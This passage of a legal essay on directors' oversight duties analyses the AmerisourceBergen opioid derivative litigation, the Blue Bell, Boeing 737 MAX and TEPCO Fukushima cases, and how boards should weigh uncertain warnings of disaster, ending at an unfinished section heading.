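The House report also described the Beckley Pharmacy in West Virginia. AmerisourceBergen had reported 109 suspicious orders from it in five months and then supplied it for almost another year. When a House committee asked the company's chief executive, Steven Collis, about the pharmacy in 2018, he said he had never heard of it.

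The number seventy overstates the independent evidence, because once a few cities had sued, hundreds of others could copy their complaints without learning anything new about the company. The reporting figures and the comparisons with rivals were better evidence that something was wrong.

In response, the directors could point to three occasions after the 2015 change when the board or its audit committee reviewed the controls. The full board received a detailed presentation in August 2017, at the request of its lead director. In April 2018 the audit committee considered an audit of the revised programme, which its minutes described as happening "for the first time". The committee received another presentation in August 2019.

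The 2017 meeting is the directors' best evidence. Managers told them that the compliance programme had every element of an effective one and that the law firm Reed Smith agreed, though it had also recommended improvements. A director who is not a lawyer might reasonably have found this reassuring. But the board spent part of the same meeting on how to improve the company's public image and took no action over the number of orders the company was reporting. Laster cared less about how often the directors had met than about what the reports contained and how little the directors did in response.

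### Red flags and yellow flags

The directors argued that subpoenas and investigations were not red flags. They relied on *Reiter v. Fairbank*, in which the Court of Chancery in 2016 dismissed a claim against Capital One's directors. The bank's cheque-cashing business had allegedly broken rules against money laundering. Its directors knew about six grand jury subpoenas, had received reports that the risk was high, and had heard that the bank's compliance programme was rated inadequate. The court called these "yellow flags of caution", which showed a growing risk that the bank would break the rules but not that it was breaking them.

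The cases differed in two ways. AmerisourceBergen's directors had seen many more warnings, including settlements and congressional findings. Laster wrote that they "did not just see red flags; they were wrapped in them." The Capital One documents also showed that the bank's directors had supervised management's efforts well enough to rule out a conscious failure to respond, even if they could have done more.

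Directors would find it hard to tell in advance when a yellow flag becomes a red flag. Laster accepted that this depends on the circumstances. He added that a settlement or a regulator's warning can show directors that the company is breaking the law, even if nobody has admitted or proved it. Otherwise a company could avoid red flags by settling every case. The safest course for a board that receives a warning is to investigate it, because *Reiter v. Fairbank* suggests that an imperfect response is much easier to defend than no response.

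### The Massey claim and the mine explosion

The shareholders' second theory was that the directors had knowingly made money by breaking the law. This is called a Massey claim, after a case involving the coal company Massey Energy. In April 2010 an explosion at Massey's Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Massey then agreed to merge with a competitor, Alpha Natural Resources. Shareholders asked the Court of Chancery to stop the merger, arguing that Massey's directors had failed to protect the value of the derivative claims against them.

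Vice Chancellor Leo Strine let the Massey merger go ahead in 2011, but he thought the shareholders had a plausible claim that the directors had tolerated a business that put profit ahead of mine-safety law. He inferred that the outside directors had gone "through the motions" of making the company obey that law. The court later dismissed the derivative claims because the plaintiffs no longer owned Massey shares after the merger, so Massey's directors were never found liable either.

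A red-flags claim concerns something the directors failed to do, whereas a Massey claim concerns something they did. AmerisourceBergen's shareholders relied on three decisions, and Laster weighed them separately:

- The pursuit of independent pharmacies was weak evidence, because selling to small pharmacies is an ordinary way to grow.
- The Walgreens alliance was stronger evidence, because the company had expected a great many more orders and hired few people to check them. But even together with the first decision, it was not enough.
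- The revised monitoring programme tipped the balance. Its apparent purpose, on the shareholders' account, was to reduce a number of reports that was already very low.

The case for the third point would have been stronger if the directors had known in March 2015 what the programme would do. A diagram in the presentation showed them that only a small fraction of orders would fail both tests, but the managers did not tell them how many orders the company was reporting then. The evidence that they knew is stronger for the later years, when they kept the programme despite the figures and the lawsuits.

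The claim against the directors depended on what they themselves knew, so showing that managers knew of wrongdoing would not have been enough. In 2011 Chris Zimmerman, who ran diversion control, emailed colleagues a song mocking addicts as "Pillbillies". The company made him chief compliance officer the following year. Laster thought the emails suggested that Zimmerman was unfit for the job, but the complaint gave no reason to believe the directors had known about them.

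Laster treated a Massey claim as separate from an oversight claim. Traynor used the term but said he did not mean to suggest it was an independent kind of claim. The difference did not affect the result.

### Two explanations for the same facts

Laster found that the facts supported two explanations. The directors might have believed the company's controls were lawful, in which case leaving them alone was a business decision. Or they might have known the controls were inadequate and chosen not to fix them.

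The second explanation requires a motive, and Laster found one in the 2021 settlement. AmerisourceBergen agreed to pay about $6.4 billion over 18 years to states and local governments. It also promised to improve its monitoring, appoint a chief diversion control officer and create a board committee to supervise the work. In return, the company and the directors received broad releases from claims. Laster thought the directors might have delayed these reforms for years because making them earlier would have implied that the old controls were defective, and because they wanted something to offer in a settlement.

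The directors objected that the shareholders had never pleaded this theory. Traynor replied that shareholders have to plead facts, not every inference a judge might draw from them.

At this stage of a Delaware lawsuit, the judge must accept the shareholders' explanation if it is reasonable, even if the directors' explanation is equally reasonable or better. A claim can therefore continue when the judge thinks there is only a 30% chance that the directors acted in bad faith, as long as bad faith is a reasonable reading of the facts. If the judge's estimate is still 30% after trial, the directors win, because the shareholders must then prove that bad faith is more likely than not.

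The rule makes sense because the best evidence of what directors were thinking comes later, when they have to hand over more documents and answer questions under oath. A judge who demanded proof of bad faith before then would dismiss many good claims. But directors who did nothing wrong may face years of litigation, or pay to end it. A ruling at this stage is not a finding of guilt.

### Dismissal because of a trial in West Virginia

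Laster concluded that both claims were otherwise strong enough to continue, but he dismissed them on 22 December 2022 because a federal judge in West Virginia had ruled, while he was considering the case, that AmerisourceBergen had obeyed the law.

Huntington and surrounding Cabell County had sued AmerisourceBergen, McKesson and Cardinal Health in 2017 for creating a public nuisance. According to allegations reported by Newsday, the three companies had delivered 81 million pills to the county over eight years. Judge David Faber heard from seventy witnesses in a trial without a jury in 2021. On 4 July 2022 he ruled for the distributors, finding that they had substantially complied with their duties and that doctors had determined the volume of opioids.

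Laster was not bound by that ruling but found it persuasive. Both shareholder claims depended on the company having broken the law, and he wrote that Faber's finding "knocks the stuffing out of" them. He rejected the suggestion that the finding was too narrow. The evidence in West Virginia had included the revised programme and shipments up to 2018, and Huntington was among the places the epidemic had hit hardest. He reasoned that if AmerisourceBergen had not broken the law there, it was unlikely to have done so elsewhere.

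This was a sensible prediction, because a judge who has heard seventy witnesses usually knows more about the facts than one who has read a complaint. But in August 2022 a panel of West Virginia state judges that handles mass litigation had already called Faber's ruling "not persuasive", according to Law360's *Cabell County Commission v. AmerisourceBergen Drug Corporation et al*.

A week after Laster's decision, the US Department of Justice sued AmerisourceBergen. Its 506-paragraph complaint alleged that the company had broken the Controlled Substances Act "on a massive scale" and had deliberately designed the revised programme to flag fewer orders. The shareholders asked Laster to reconsider. He refused, holding that the filing of the complaint was not newly discovered evidence and that its contents added too little to what the shareholders had already alleged.

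### Why the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the dismissal

The Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's decision on 18 December 2023. Traynor agreed with Laster that the complaint was strong enough, but gave two reasons why the West Virginia ruling could not defeat it.

The first was about judicial notice, a rule that lets a court accept something as true without proof. Delaware has one rule for law and another for facts. A court may look up another state's law, but it may accept a fact without proof only if the fact is not open to reasonable dispute, such as the date of an election.

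Laster had relied on the rule about law because Faber's ruling was a published judgment. Traynor thought this was a mistake, because whether AmerisourceBergen had complied with the Controlled Substances Act was a question of fact, as Faber himself had said, even though the answer appeared in a judgment. Traynor also thought the answer was plainly open to dispute, since the shareholders were disputing it with specific allegations that Laster himself had found adequate.

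Traynor also borrowed an argument from a federal appeals court. The doctrine of collateral estoppel can already stop people from reopening an issue they have litigated and lost. That doctrine would be unnecessary if one court could accept a fact merely because another court had found it. Its limits also protect people who took no part in the earlier case. AmerisourceBergen's shareholders were not parties to the Huntington trial and had no chance to present their evidence there.

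Laster had called Faber's findings persuasive rather than binding, but Traynor thought the label made no difference. The claim failed only because of the findings, so in practice Laster had treated them as conclusive.

The second reason was that a court decides whether demand was futile as of the day the shareholders file their complaint. These shareholders filed on 30 December 2021, six months before Faber ruled. On the facts alleged, the directors faced a substantial likelihood of liability that day, so the shareholders had the right to sue. Laster had reasoned that he could use Faber's findings because they were about earlier events, but Traynor held that using them still meant testing futility at a later date. Traynor left open some exceptions, for instance if the shareholders sold their shares or another court made a ruling that bound them.

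In Lebanon County Employees' Retirement Fund's *Appellants' Opening Brief* (2023), the shareholders warned that demand futility would become a "moving target" if later rulings counted, and asked what would happen if a higher court reversed the ruling that had ended their case. Less than two years after the Delaware Supreme Court's decision, a federal appeals court threw out the West Virginia judgment. If the dismissal had stood, the shareholders would have lost their claim because of findings that no longer had any legal force.

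### The directors' remaining defences

The directors also argued that the complaint was inadequate even without the West Virginia ruling. They said that the definition of a suspicious order was vague, that no court had found the company liable, and that no regulator or outside expert had told the board its system was illegal. Traynor replied that the directors had received so many warnings that they should have cleared up any vagueness by 2017 at the latest, and that they did not need an official finding to know something was wrong.

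A better defence was that lawyers had told the board the system was lawful. Delaware's corporation statute protects directors who rely in good faith on experts. Traynor accepted this principle but held that it could not defeat the claim at this stage, because the many warnings over many years made it reasonable to infer that the directors had stopped believing the lawyers' advice. The advice could still have helped them at trial. Under the ruling, an expert's approval does not protect directors who have strong reasons to doubt it.

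Finally, the directors argued that if unproven lawsuits could require a board to replace its compliance system, companies would be afraid to defend themselves and good people would refuse to serve as directors. Traynor saw no reason why companies with sound defences would stop using them.

He may have dismissed the argument too quickly. Suppose hundreds of plaintiffs challenge controls that a board honestly thinks are lawful. They will call it an admission if the board strengthens the controls, but shareholders may say it ignored the warnings if it doesn't. The board can still ask why the company reports so few orders, examine the answer and record its reasons. AmerisourceBergen's directors might have avoided this lawsuit if they had done that in 2017.

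### Did the company break the law?

Delaware's courts never decided whether AmerisourceBergen had broken the Controlled Substances Act. The federal courts are still arguing about it.

On 28 October 2025 the federal appeals court for the region that includes West Virginia vacated Faber's judgment. Keenan, writing for three judges, held that Faber had misunderstood the distributors' duties. Faber thought they only had to avoid supplying pharmacies that were practically part of the illegal market. Keenan held that they also had to look for signs of diversion in each order, because much of the damage has been done by the time a pharmacy becomes part of that market.

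Some of the evidence looked different under the wider duty. Between 2007 and 2011, one Cabell County pharmacy placed 775 orders that exceeded AmerisourceBergen's limit, and the company reported 16 of them. An employee had warned pharmacies when they were close to their limits, so that they could ask for higher ones and keep their orders from being reported. The company raised one pharmacy's limit because opioids were the pharmacy's main business, and less than a year later the DEA blocked that pharmacy from buying them.

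AmerisourceBergen's formula for the limits could also have let orders grow without attracting attention. According to Keenan, the company set a pharmacy's monthly limit at three times its average monthly purchases over the previous four months. Suppose a pharmacy has been buying 10,000 pills a month, which gives it a limit of 30,000. If it buys 29,000 in one month, its average rises to 14,750 and its limit to 44,250. It can then buy 44,000 the next month, and its limit rises to 69,750. The pharmacy has more than quadrupled its monthly purchases in two months without reaching its limit.

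Keenan sent the case back to Faber to decide again under the correct standard, without finding that the distributors had broken the law. The companies again faced a $2.5 billion claim to pay for measures such as addiction treatment (Bloomberg Law, *Opioid Distributors Must Face $2.5 Billion Suit After Ruling*, 2025). In January 2026 they argued that the appeals court had left Faber's factual findings intact, according to Mealey's *Parties Debate State Of Public Nuisance Opioid Case After Remand* (2026).

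Faber ruled for the distributors again in November 2026, holding that the city and county had not proved a public nuisance (Beck, 2026, *Cabell lawyers didn't prove opioid flood was a 'public nuisance,' judge rules*). In his view, doctors mostly acting in good faith had prescribed too many opioids, and a distributor does not act unreasonably by filling bulk orders for such prescriptions. The plaintiffs plan to appeal (Jenkins, 2026, *Judge rules against Cabell-Huntington again in lawsuit against Big 3 opioid distributors*).

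Doctors' good faith is a stronger defense to the nuisance claim than it would have been to the shareholders' claim, because it bears directly on who caused the epidemic. But a distributor must report an unusually large order even if the prescriptions behind it later prove genuine. Directors who knew the company was ignoring that duty would have been disloyal even if the unreported orders harmed no one, although the shareholders would still have had to connect the company's losses to the breach.

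The ruling came too late to affect the derivative claim, which had already settled. If the case had gone to trial, the directors could have argued that the company had complied with the law, and they might have won.

### Why the danger of opioids was not the issue

Suppose two distributors each serve a town with an opioid problem. The first ships a huge number of pills but checks every order, and reports and holds back the suspicious ones. Hundreds of people die from pills that doctors prescribed in good faith. The second ships far fewer pills, and few people die, but its directors know that it ignores suspicious orders to avoid losing sales. If the second company later pays a large fine, its shareholders have a good Massey claim. The first company's shareholders have none, although it did much more harm.

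Congress and the DEA had already decided which precautions opioid distributors must take, so the two Delaware courts could ask whether AmerisourceBergen's directors had knowingly disregarded them. Neither court considered how many opioids the company should have sold, or whether relieving pain was worth the deaths from addiction. In the Shell case, by contrast, ClientEarth asked the court to fault a strategy that no comparable English statute prohibited.

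The danger of opioids still mattered as evidence because it supported the claim that the directors had noticed the problem and chosen to do nothing. A board might overlook a low number of reports about a harmless product, but that is much harder to do when the product is killing tens of thousands of people a year and prosecutors are asking about it.

A Massey claim depends on a knowing violation of the law, so it protects the public only as much as the law does. A company can make such a claim less likely by getting the law changed. Between 2014 and 2016 AmerisourceBergen spent $3.8 million lobbying Congress to pass a bill that made it harder for the DEA to suspend distributors immediately, and Congress passed it in 2016. Traynor mentions the lobbying among the facts, but lobbying is legal, and a director who honestly thinks a weaker law would help the company is not disloyal for supporting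 one.

The shareholders also made a broader argument to the Delaware Supreme Court: directors who choose weaker compliance despite red flags act in bad faith, and so can be liable, even if the company turns out not to have broken the law. Laster had dismissed both claims because he could no longer infer a violation. The Supreme Court reversed him without deciding whether directors can be liable when the company broke no law.

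## Warnings of disaster: Blue Bell, Boeing and Fukushima

AmerisourceBergen's directors allegedly ignored evidence that their company was breaking the law. A board may also learn of a danger that involves no broken law, and must then decide how much to spend on preventing something that will probably not happen.

Shareholders have sued over three different failures to deal with such dangers. The board of the ice cream maker Blue Bell had never arranged to receive reports on food safety. Boeing's board allegedly ignored a clear warning when one of the company's new aircraft crashed. Executives of Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, heard a warning that experts disputed and decided to wait for more research.

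### Blue Bell's ice cream

In April 2015 Blue Bell recalled all its products because listeria, a bacterium that can make food deadly, had spread through its plants. Three people died. The company stopped production, laid off over a third of its workers and ran so short of cash that it sold an investor the right to acquire 42% of its shares.

A Blue Bell shareholder obtained board records and brought a derivative claim, which reached the Delaware Supreme Court. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Chief Justice Leo Strine (2019), who had earlier written the Massey decision, described a long series of warnings to management. From 2009, inspectors found condensation dripping into ice cream cartons, poor hand-washing and a spider's web near the ingredients. Tests found listeria five times in 2013 and ten times in 2014.

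According to the complaint, none of this reached the directors. The minutes of their 2014 meetings mention sanitation once, when the head of operations told them that an outside audit had gone well. On 13 February 2015 Blue Bell learned that Texas officials had found listeria in its products. The board met six days later and did not discuss it. The directors heard about the problem only after a limited recall, and they left the response to management.

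The shareholder's case rested on three things the board did not have:

- a committee responsible for food safety;
- regular time at board meetings to discuss it;
- a rule that managers must send the board important safety reports.

The Court of Chancery had dismissed the claim because Blue Bell had a sanitation manual, outside auditors and government inspections, and because managers regularly told the board about operations. In its view, the shareholder was really complaining that these controls had worked badly. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed. Strine pointed out that the controls had informed managers, not directors. Managers discuss operations at almost any board meeting, so the duty of oversight would mean nothing if such discussions satisfied it. The board had no arrangement for monitoring food safety, the company's most important safety risk, and he inferred that the directors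 had not tried in good faith to monitor it.

Directors only have to try, which is a low standard. Strine said the court was not judging how effective a reporting system had been, and he cited a 2015 decision that dismissed a claim against General Motors' directors even though customers had died. GM's board had a system for hearing about risks, and the plaintiffs argued only that it should have had a better one. If Blue Bell's board had set up a food safety committee that met four times a year and asked poor questions, the claim against its directors would probably have been dismissed too.

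Without a duty to set up a reporting system, directors could avoid liability by staying ignorant, because a director who never sees a safety report cannot be accused of ignoring the red flags in it. Shapira considers preventing this "willful blindness" the main purpose of the rule.

The shareholder also sued two executives, and to pursue that claim he had to cast doubt on the impartiality of directors holding eight of the board's 15 votes. The Court of Chancery counted only seven such votes, but Strine added that of W.J. Rankin, a former finance chief who owed his 28-year career to the chief executive's family. The family had also led a campaign that raised over $450,000 to name a college building after him. Ties like these can be close enough to let a claim continue, although a friendship with Mark Zuckerberg was not enough in the Facebook case.

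The Delaware Supreme Court did not find anyone liable. It only let the shareholder gather evidence to prove his allegations.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

A Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed in October 2018, and another flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. Both involved MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor.

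Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety from 2011 until April 2019, the month after the second crash, according to LexPlug's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, a summary of the shareholders' case. The board also had no regular process requiring managers to report on safety, so directors heard about it when managers chose to raise it. Employees complained that pressure to build the 737 MAX quickly was making it less safe, but their complaints did not reach the board. Boeing's technical pilots had also failed to tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that MCAS relied on one sensor.

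Vice Chancellor Zurn (2021) let most of the claim against the directors continue in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. The D&O Diary (2021), a blog about directors' liability, explains that the shareholders had adequately alleged that the board had not set up a way to oversee safety before the Lion Air crash, and that it had ignored red flags between that crash and the second.

The case against Boeing's directors is stronger for the period between the two crashes, which were less than five months apart. A positive listeria test may have an innocent explanation, but the loss of a nearly new aircraft with everyone on board is very hard to mistake for routine trouble. The directors could not have known the full cause at once, since accident investigations take months, but they could have asked what the engineers suspected and whether the model should keep flying in the meantime.

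According to JD Supra, Zurn also wrote that the board had "publicly lied" about whether and how it monitored the aircraft's safety. Such a lie is useful evidence of bad faith, because directors who take credit for supervision that never happened probably know they should have provided it.

Like the Blue Bell ruling, this one decided only whether the lawsuit could go ahead. According to Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, Zurn found that a majority of the directors faced a substantial likelihood of liability on all but one of the claims, and dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers. The case settled for $237.5 million, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

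### Mission-critical risks and safety regulation

Strine called food safety "essential and mission critical" for Blue Bell because the company sold little except ice cream, and customers would not buy ice cream they thought could kill them. A mission-critical risk is so central to the business that the board itself must try to monitor it, while directors can more easily leave less important risks to managers.

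The test depends on how important a risk is to the company, which can differ from how dangerous it is to the public. In 2021 the Court of Chancery held that illegal cigarette shipments were not a mission-critical risk for FedEx because they made up an "infinitesimal fraction" of its business, according to ACC Docket's *Managing Caremark Risks*. A large conglomerate might make the same argument about a small laboratory that handles deadly viruses. Its shareholders could reply that an escaped virus would ruin the whole company, however little the laboratory earned.

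A company's own statements can also show that a risk is important. When shareholders sued over sexual harassment at McDonald's, the court looked at how the company described "respectful workplaces" in its policies and publicity. ACC Docket concludes that such statements can help define what is critical to a business. A company that publicly calls safety its highest priority would have trouble arguing in court that safety was too minor to need the board's attention.

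Blue Bell and Boeing both worked under detailed safety regulation, which helped the shareholders. It showed that the government regarded these risks as serious, and it produced warnings that a working reporting system would have passed to the board. Blue Bell's directors argued in their defence that the company had to meet federal and state food safety rules and that inspectors visited regularly. Strine replied that following such rules showed, at best, that managers had met some standard requirements. He did not require the shareholder to find a statute ordering the board to set up a safety committee.

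It is much less certain that an oversight claim can succeed when no outside rules cover the danger. In 2020 hackers hid malicious code in software updates from SolarWinds, whose customers included government agencies and large companies. Shareholders sued the company's directors for neglecting cybersecurity. In 2022 the Court of Chancery accepted that cybersecurity was mission-critical for a software company but dismissed the claim, partly because SolarWinds had not broken any law. ACC Docket reports that the court left open a claim over a pure business risk, but only in an "extreme" case.

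This caution makes sense because every company that fails has misjudged some business risk, and if each misjudgement could support an oversight claim, courts would show directors little deference. Strine cited a 2009 decision that dismissed a claim against Citigroup's directors after the bank lost billions of dollars on mortgages. But the reasoning fits a bad loan much better than a product that may kill people. Blue Bell's directors would have had just as much reason to ask about listeria if Congress had never regulated ice cream. A court could treat a risk of mass death as extreme without allowing claims about every failed investment, though no Delaware ruling yet guarantees that it would.

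### The tsunami estimate at Fukushima

Boeing's directors had already seen one of their aircraft crash, whereas TEPCO's executives had only a forecast to warn them. In July 2002 the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, a Japanese government body, published an assessment that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2, of a kind that causes unusually large tsunamis, could strike anywhere along a trench off north-eastern Japan that runs past Fukushima. It put the chance of one within 30 years at about 20%.

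The experts counted three such earthquakes in roughly 400 years, or about one every 133 years. If these earthquakes strike at random, the chance of at least one in the next 30 years is 1 − e^(−30/133), or about 20%. That figure covered the whole region, so the chance for the sea off Fukushima alone was much smaller. No such earthquake had ever been recorded there, but the experts included the area because they thought it had the same structure as places where such earthquakes had happened.

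Disaster planners in Japan's Cabinet Office thought the assessment was too weakly supported to justify expensive defences and would have preferred not to publish it, according to the 2025 judgment in the shareholders' case, published by the Courts of Japan. They settled for a warning in the preface that the figures contained errors. In 2003 the earthquake body graded the reliability of its own assessments from A to D, and gave this one an A for the size of the earthquake but a C for its location and a C for its probability.

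Many seismologists nevertheless took it seriously. In a 2004 survey, they gave an average weight of 60% to the view that such an earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench, and 40% to the view that it would not happen off Fukushima.

In 2006 Japan's nuclear regulator told power companies to check their plants against new earthquake guidelines. TEPCO asked an engineering subsidiary to calculate how high a tsunami the 2002 assessment implied for Fukushima Daiichi. In spring 2008 the subsidiary estimated a height of up to 15.7 metres. The company's existing estimate was 5.5 metres, and four of the plant's six reactors stood on ground only 10 metres above the reference level.

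On 10 June 2008, TEPCO's engineers spent more than an hour and a half explaining the result to Sakae Muto, then deputy head of the nuclear division. They said that if the company relied on a wall alone to keep out such a wave, it would need one about 10 metres high on top of the 10-metre ground. Their main argument was that the regulator's experts would not approve the safety check if TEPCO left out the 2002 assessment. When Muto asked about the evidence, the lead engineer admitted that the assessment gave no clear basis for its conclusion, although scientists could not rule it out.

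Muto asked for more information about the probabilities, possible defences and the permits for a breakwater. By early August he had settled on a different plan and reported it to his superior, Ichiro Takekuro. TEPCO would ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the assessment, and would build defences if the study showed they were needed.

TEPCO did not give the regulator the 15.7-metre estimate until 7 March 2011, according to the Supreme Court of Japan (2025). Four days later a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a tsunami over the plant. The water cut off power to the reactors' cooling systems, and three reactors melted down.

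### Two courts, one warning

In November 2011 shareholders asked TEPCO's corporate auditors to sue the people responsible. The auditors did not, so the shareholders sued in the Tokyo District Court themselves in March 2012, according to CNIC's *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster*. The defendants were five former executives, all of whom had been directors, and the shareholders accused them of breaching their duty of care. Under Japanese law the shareholders did not have to prove bad faith, whereas shareholders seeking damages in Delaware usually do.

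They also easily showed harm to the company. Japanese law makes a nuclear operator pay for accident damage even if the operator was not at fault, so much of the public's loss became TEPCO's loss too.

In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of the five to pay TEPCO ¥13.3 trillion, or about $97 billion. The sum consisted of ¥7.1 trillion for compensating victims, ¥4.6 trillion for decontamination and ¥1.6 trillion for dismantling the plant. The court considered the 2002 assessment scientifically credible and held that the executives should have acted on it promptly. The fifth defendant, Akio Komori, had also breached his duty, but only from about July 2010, when it was probably too late to prevent the accident.

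The Tokyo High Court reversed the decision on 6 June 2025. It accepted that a nuclear accident could threaten the country's survival, and that operators therefore have a social responsibility to prevent even a very unlikely one. But it held that the executives owed TEPCO a legal duty to act only if they could have foreseen a dangerous tsunami clearly enough. In judging this, it weighed the scale of the possible harm against the importance of electricity. TEPCO's two Fukushima plants generated about 23% of the power its region needed, and the government was promoting nuclear energy.

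The judges decided that the 2002 assessment was not a good enough reason to require defences. The law professor Yoichiro Hamabe explains in *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima* that the judges relied on disagreement among seismologists and on the assessment's absence from the plans of public bodies, including the Central Disaster Prevention Council. Hamabe prefers the District Court's ruling. In his view, the executives received the warning and then looked for other experts whose opinions would justify delay.

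The low reliability grade and the engineer's admission both support the High Court. The behaviour of other public bodies is weaker evidence, because a council planning for a whole coastline can sensibly concentrate on more likely disasters, while the 2006 guidelines required nuclear plants to withstand even extremely rare tsunamis. The government was not impartial either. JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* reports that in 2012 a parliamentary commission called the accident a "manmade disaster" that resulted from collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO.

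Other nuclear operators provide a better comparison. TEPCO's engineers told Muto in June 2008 that Japan Atomic Power and the Japan Atomic Energy Agency were basing their planned response on the 2002 assessment. Tohoku Electric intended to ask experts to support its view that it did not have to use the assessment. Competent operators were therefore reacting differently to the same document. This difference would help the executives under the test from the Shell case, because waiting might fall within the range of reasonable decisions.

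The shareholders have appealed to the Supreme Court of Japan, which does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. Two of its earlier decisions are unfavourable to them. In June 2022 the court held by three votes to one that the state was not liable to victims of the accident. On 5 March 2025 it upheld the acquittals of Muto and Takekuro on charges of professional negligence causing death and injury, because the 2002 assessment had not shown them a "realistic possibility" of a tsunami that would flood the site.

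The acquittals do not settle the shareholders' case. Prosecutors had to prove foreseeability beyond reasonable doubt, but civil cases have a lower standard of proof. The prosecution also failed to show that TEPCO could have finished building defences in time, so it had to argue that the executives should have shut the plant down. The judges thought such a drastic step required a stronger warning.

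### What TEPCO could have done in time

Johnston's *Former Tepco executives ordered to pay ¥13 trillion to company over Fukushima* reports that the executives argued they would not have had enough time to prepare for the tsunami even if they had foreseen it. The District Court disagreed, finding that TEPCO could have made the main buildings and important equipment rooms watertight in about two years, and that this would probably have prevented the disaster.

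A sea wall might not have worked. In the 2008 calculation, the tsunami reached 15.7 metres on the south side of the site but only 9.3 metres in front of the four lower reactors, below the ground they stood on. A wall designed from those figures could have left the side in front of the reactors open, and in 2011 the sea came over that side. The majority in the June 2022 case reasoned similarly and thought the accident would probably have happened even if the government had ordered TEPCO to build defences. JAIF, a nuclear industry association, reported that the case had focused on the reliability of the assessment and on whether anyone could have prevented the accident.

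Watertight doors are useful wherever the water comes from, and people had thought of them before the disaster. Slides for a management meeting in February 2008 proposed better seals on the buildings' doors and other openings, although these were meant for a tsunami of about 7.7 metres. All five defendants attended, and the High Court found that they had probably received a brief explanation of the slides but had not agreed on any plan.

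Justice Koichi Kusano, who agreed with the acquittals, wrote in a separate opinion that TEPCO had a duty to take a much cheaper step and promptly send the 15.7-metre estimate to the government. The minister could then have ordered the company to protect the plant. Each reactor had to stop for inspection at least every 13 months and could not have restarted until the company complied. All the endangered reactors might therefore have been off when the tsunami arrived.

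Kusano admitted that the government might not have given the order, and its record on the 2002 assessment gives reason to doubt that it would have. But his suggestion gives a company another option besides shutting a plant down or waiting for more research. The company can tell a regulator about a danger while it is still unsure how seriously to take it. The regulator can then consider the whole public's interests, which a director has no general duty to do.

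### How likely must a disaster be?

There is a strong argument that directors should act on weaker warnings when the possible harm is greater. If a precaution costs B and would prevent a disaster that costs L, it saves money on average when the chance of disaster is greater than B ÷ L, and this threshold falls as L rises. The American judge Learned Hand used this comparison in 1947 to decide whether a barge owner had been careless.

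The table applies the formula to TEPCO, using the District Court's figure of ¥13.3 trillion as the loss. The costs of the three steps are invented round numbers.

| Step | Assumed cost | Chance of disaster that would justify it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Report the estimate to the regulator | ¥13 million | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Make the buildings watertight | ¥13 billion | 1 in 1,000 |
| Close the plant | ¥1.3 trillion | 1 in 10 |

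Estimating the chance of disaster is harder. If a quarter of the 20% earthquake risk in the 2002 assessment applied to the sea off Fukushima, the risk there was 5% over 30 years. If the assessment had a 60% chance of being right, as the seismologists' survey suggested, the risk falls to 3%. That is probably too high for the risk of a meltdown, because not every such earthquake would cause one.

TEPCO also had a much lower estimate, from a study it received in 2004 that used a still-experimental method. The study gave the same view of the trench a weight of 50% and put the annual chance of a 10-metre tsunami at one of the reactors slightly below 1 in 100,000. That is about 0.03% over 30 years, a hundredth of the other figure.

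At either 3% or 0.03%, reporting the 15.7-metre estimate would have been worthwhile, but closing the plant would not. If TEPCO counted only its own losses, making the buildings watertight would have been worth the money at 3% but not at 0.03%. If the total loss to the public was ten times as large, it would have been worth the money at both percentages.

The calculation also applies when experts disagree. If a warning has a 40% chance of being wrong, the risk is 40% smaller than the warning suggests, but it does not disappear. A court that ignores a forecast because it was not reliable enough treats a 60% chance of being right as zero. When the possible loss is immense, even a forecast that is probably wrong can justify a cheap precaution.

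The High Court's defenders could reply that if the probability needed to justify action keeps falling as the predicted harm grows, anyone can demand action by predicting something worse. A claim that a product has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing $1 quadrillion in damage would justify spending $1 million. If the forecaster doubles the predicted damage, the company should spend twice as much, even without new evidence. Precautions can also be dangerous. Closing nuclear plants may cause power cuts or increase coal burning, and coal smoke kills people.

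That is a sound objection to obeying every frightening forecast, and a good reason for a judge to look closely at where the numbers come from. The 2002 assessment was much better supported than a guess. A government panel had based it on recorded earthquakes, most seismologists in the survey gave it substantial weight, and TEPCO's own engineers had used it to calculate a water level at particular buildings. Forecasts of an AI catastrophe have no comparable historical record, so directors would have to rely more on tests of the model itself. A test showing that a model can give useful help with a biological weapon is more like the 15.7-metre calculation than like a general prediction of doom.

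Further study can also be a reasonable response to a doubtful warning, but the danger continues during the study. About two years and seven months passed between TEPCO's decision in the summer of 2008 and the tsunami. That delay carried an expected loss of about ¥34 billion at the higher estimate of 3% over 30 years, and about ¥340 million at the lower estimate. A careful board could have set a deadline for the study and paid for the cheaper protections in the meantime.

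A warning may have even less effect when shareholders try to use it before an accident. Japan's company law lets them ask a court to stop directors from doing something that threatens the company with irreparable damage. Shareholders of Hokuriku Electric asked a court to block the restart of the Shika nuclear plant, arguing that an accident was likely and that the restart was too expensive. The court dismissed the claim, according to a judgment published by the Courts of Japan.

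Hiroyuki Kawai, who leads the TEPCO shareholders' lawyers, said the High Court's ruling would lead to serious nuclear accidents, the Taipei Times reported. But according to Hamabe, the court suggested that TEPCO's present directors might be liable if a similar accident happened again, because they now know what a tsunami can do. That may make Japan's nuclear plants safer, but liability that depends on lessons from an earlier disaster offers no protection against one that nobody survives.

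## What directors pay after the harm

TEPCO's shareholders sued after three reactors melted down, and AmerisourceBergen's sued after the opioid epidemic killed many thousands of people. At that stage, a lawsuit can protect the public only by making other directors more careful. How careful they become depends partly on what the defendants lost.

The directors of AmerisourceBergen, by then renamed Cencora, settled the opioid claim for $111.25 million in August 2025, and their insurers paid all of it.

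### Six and a half years

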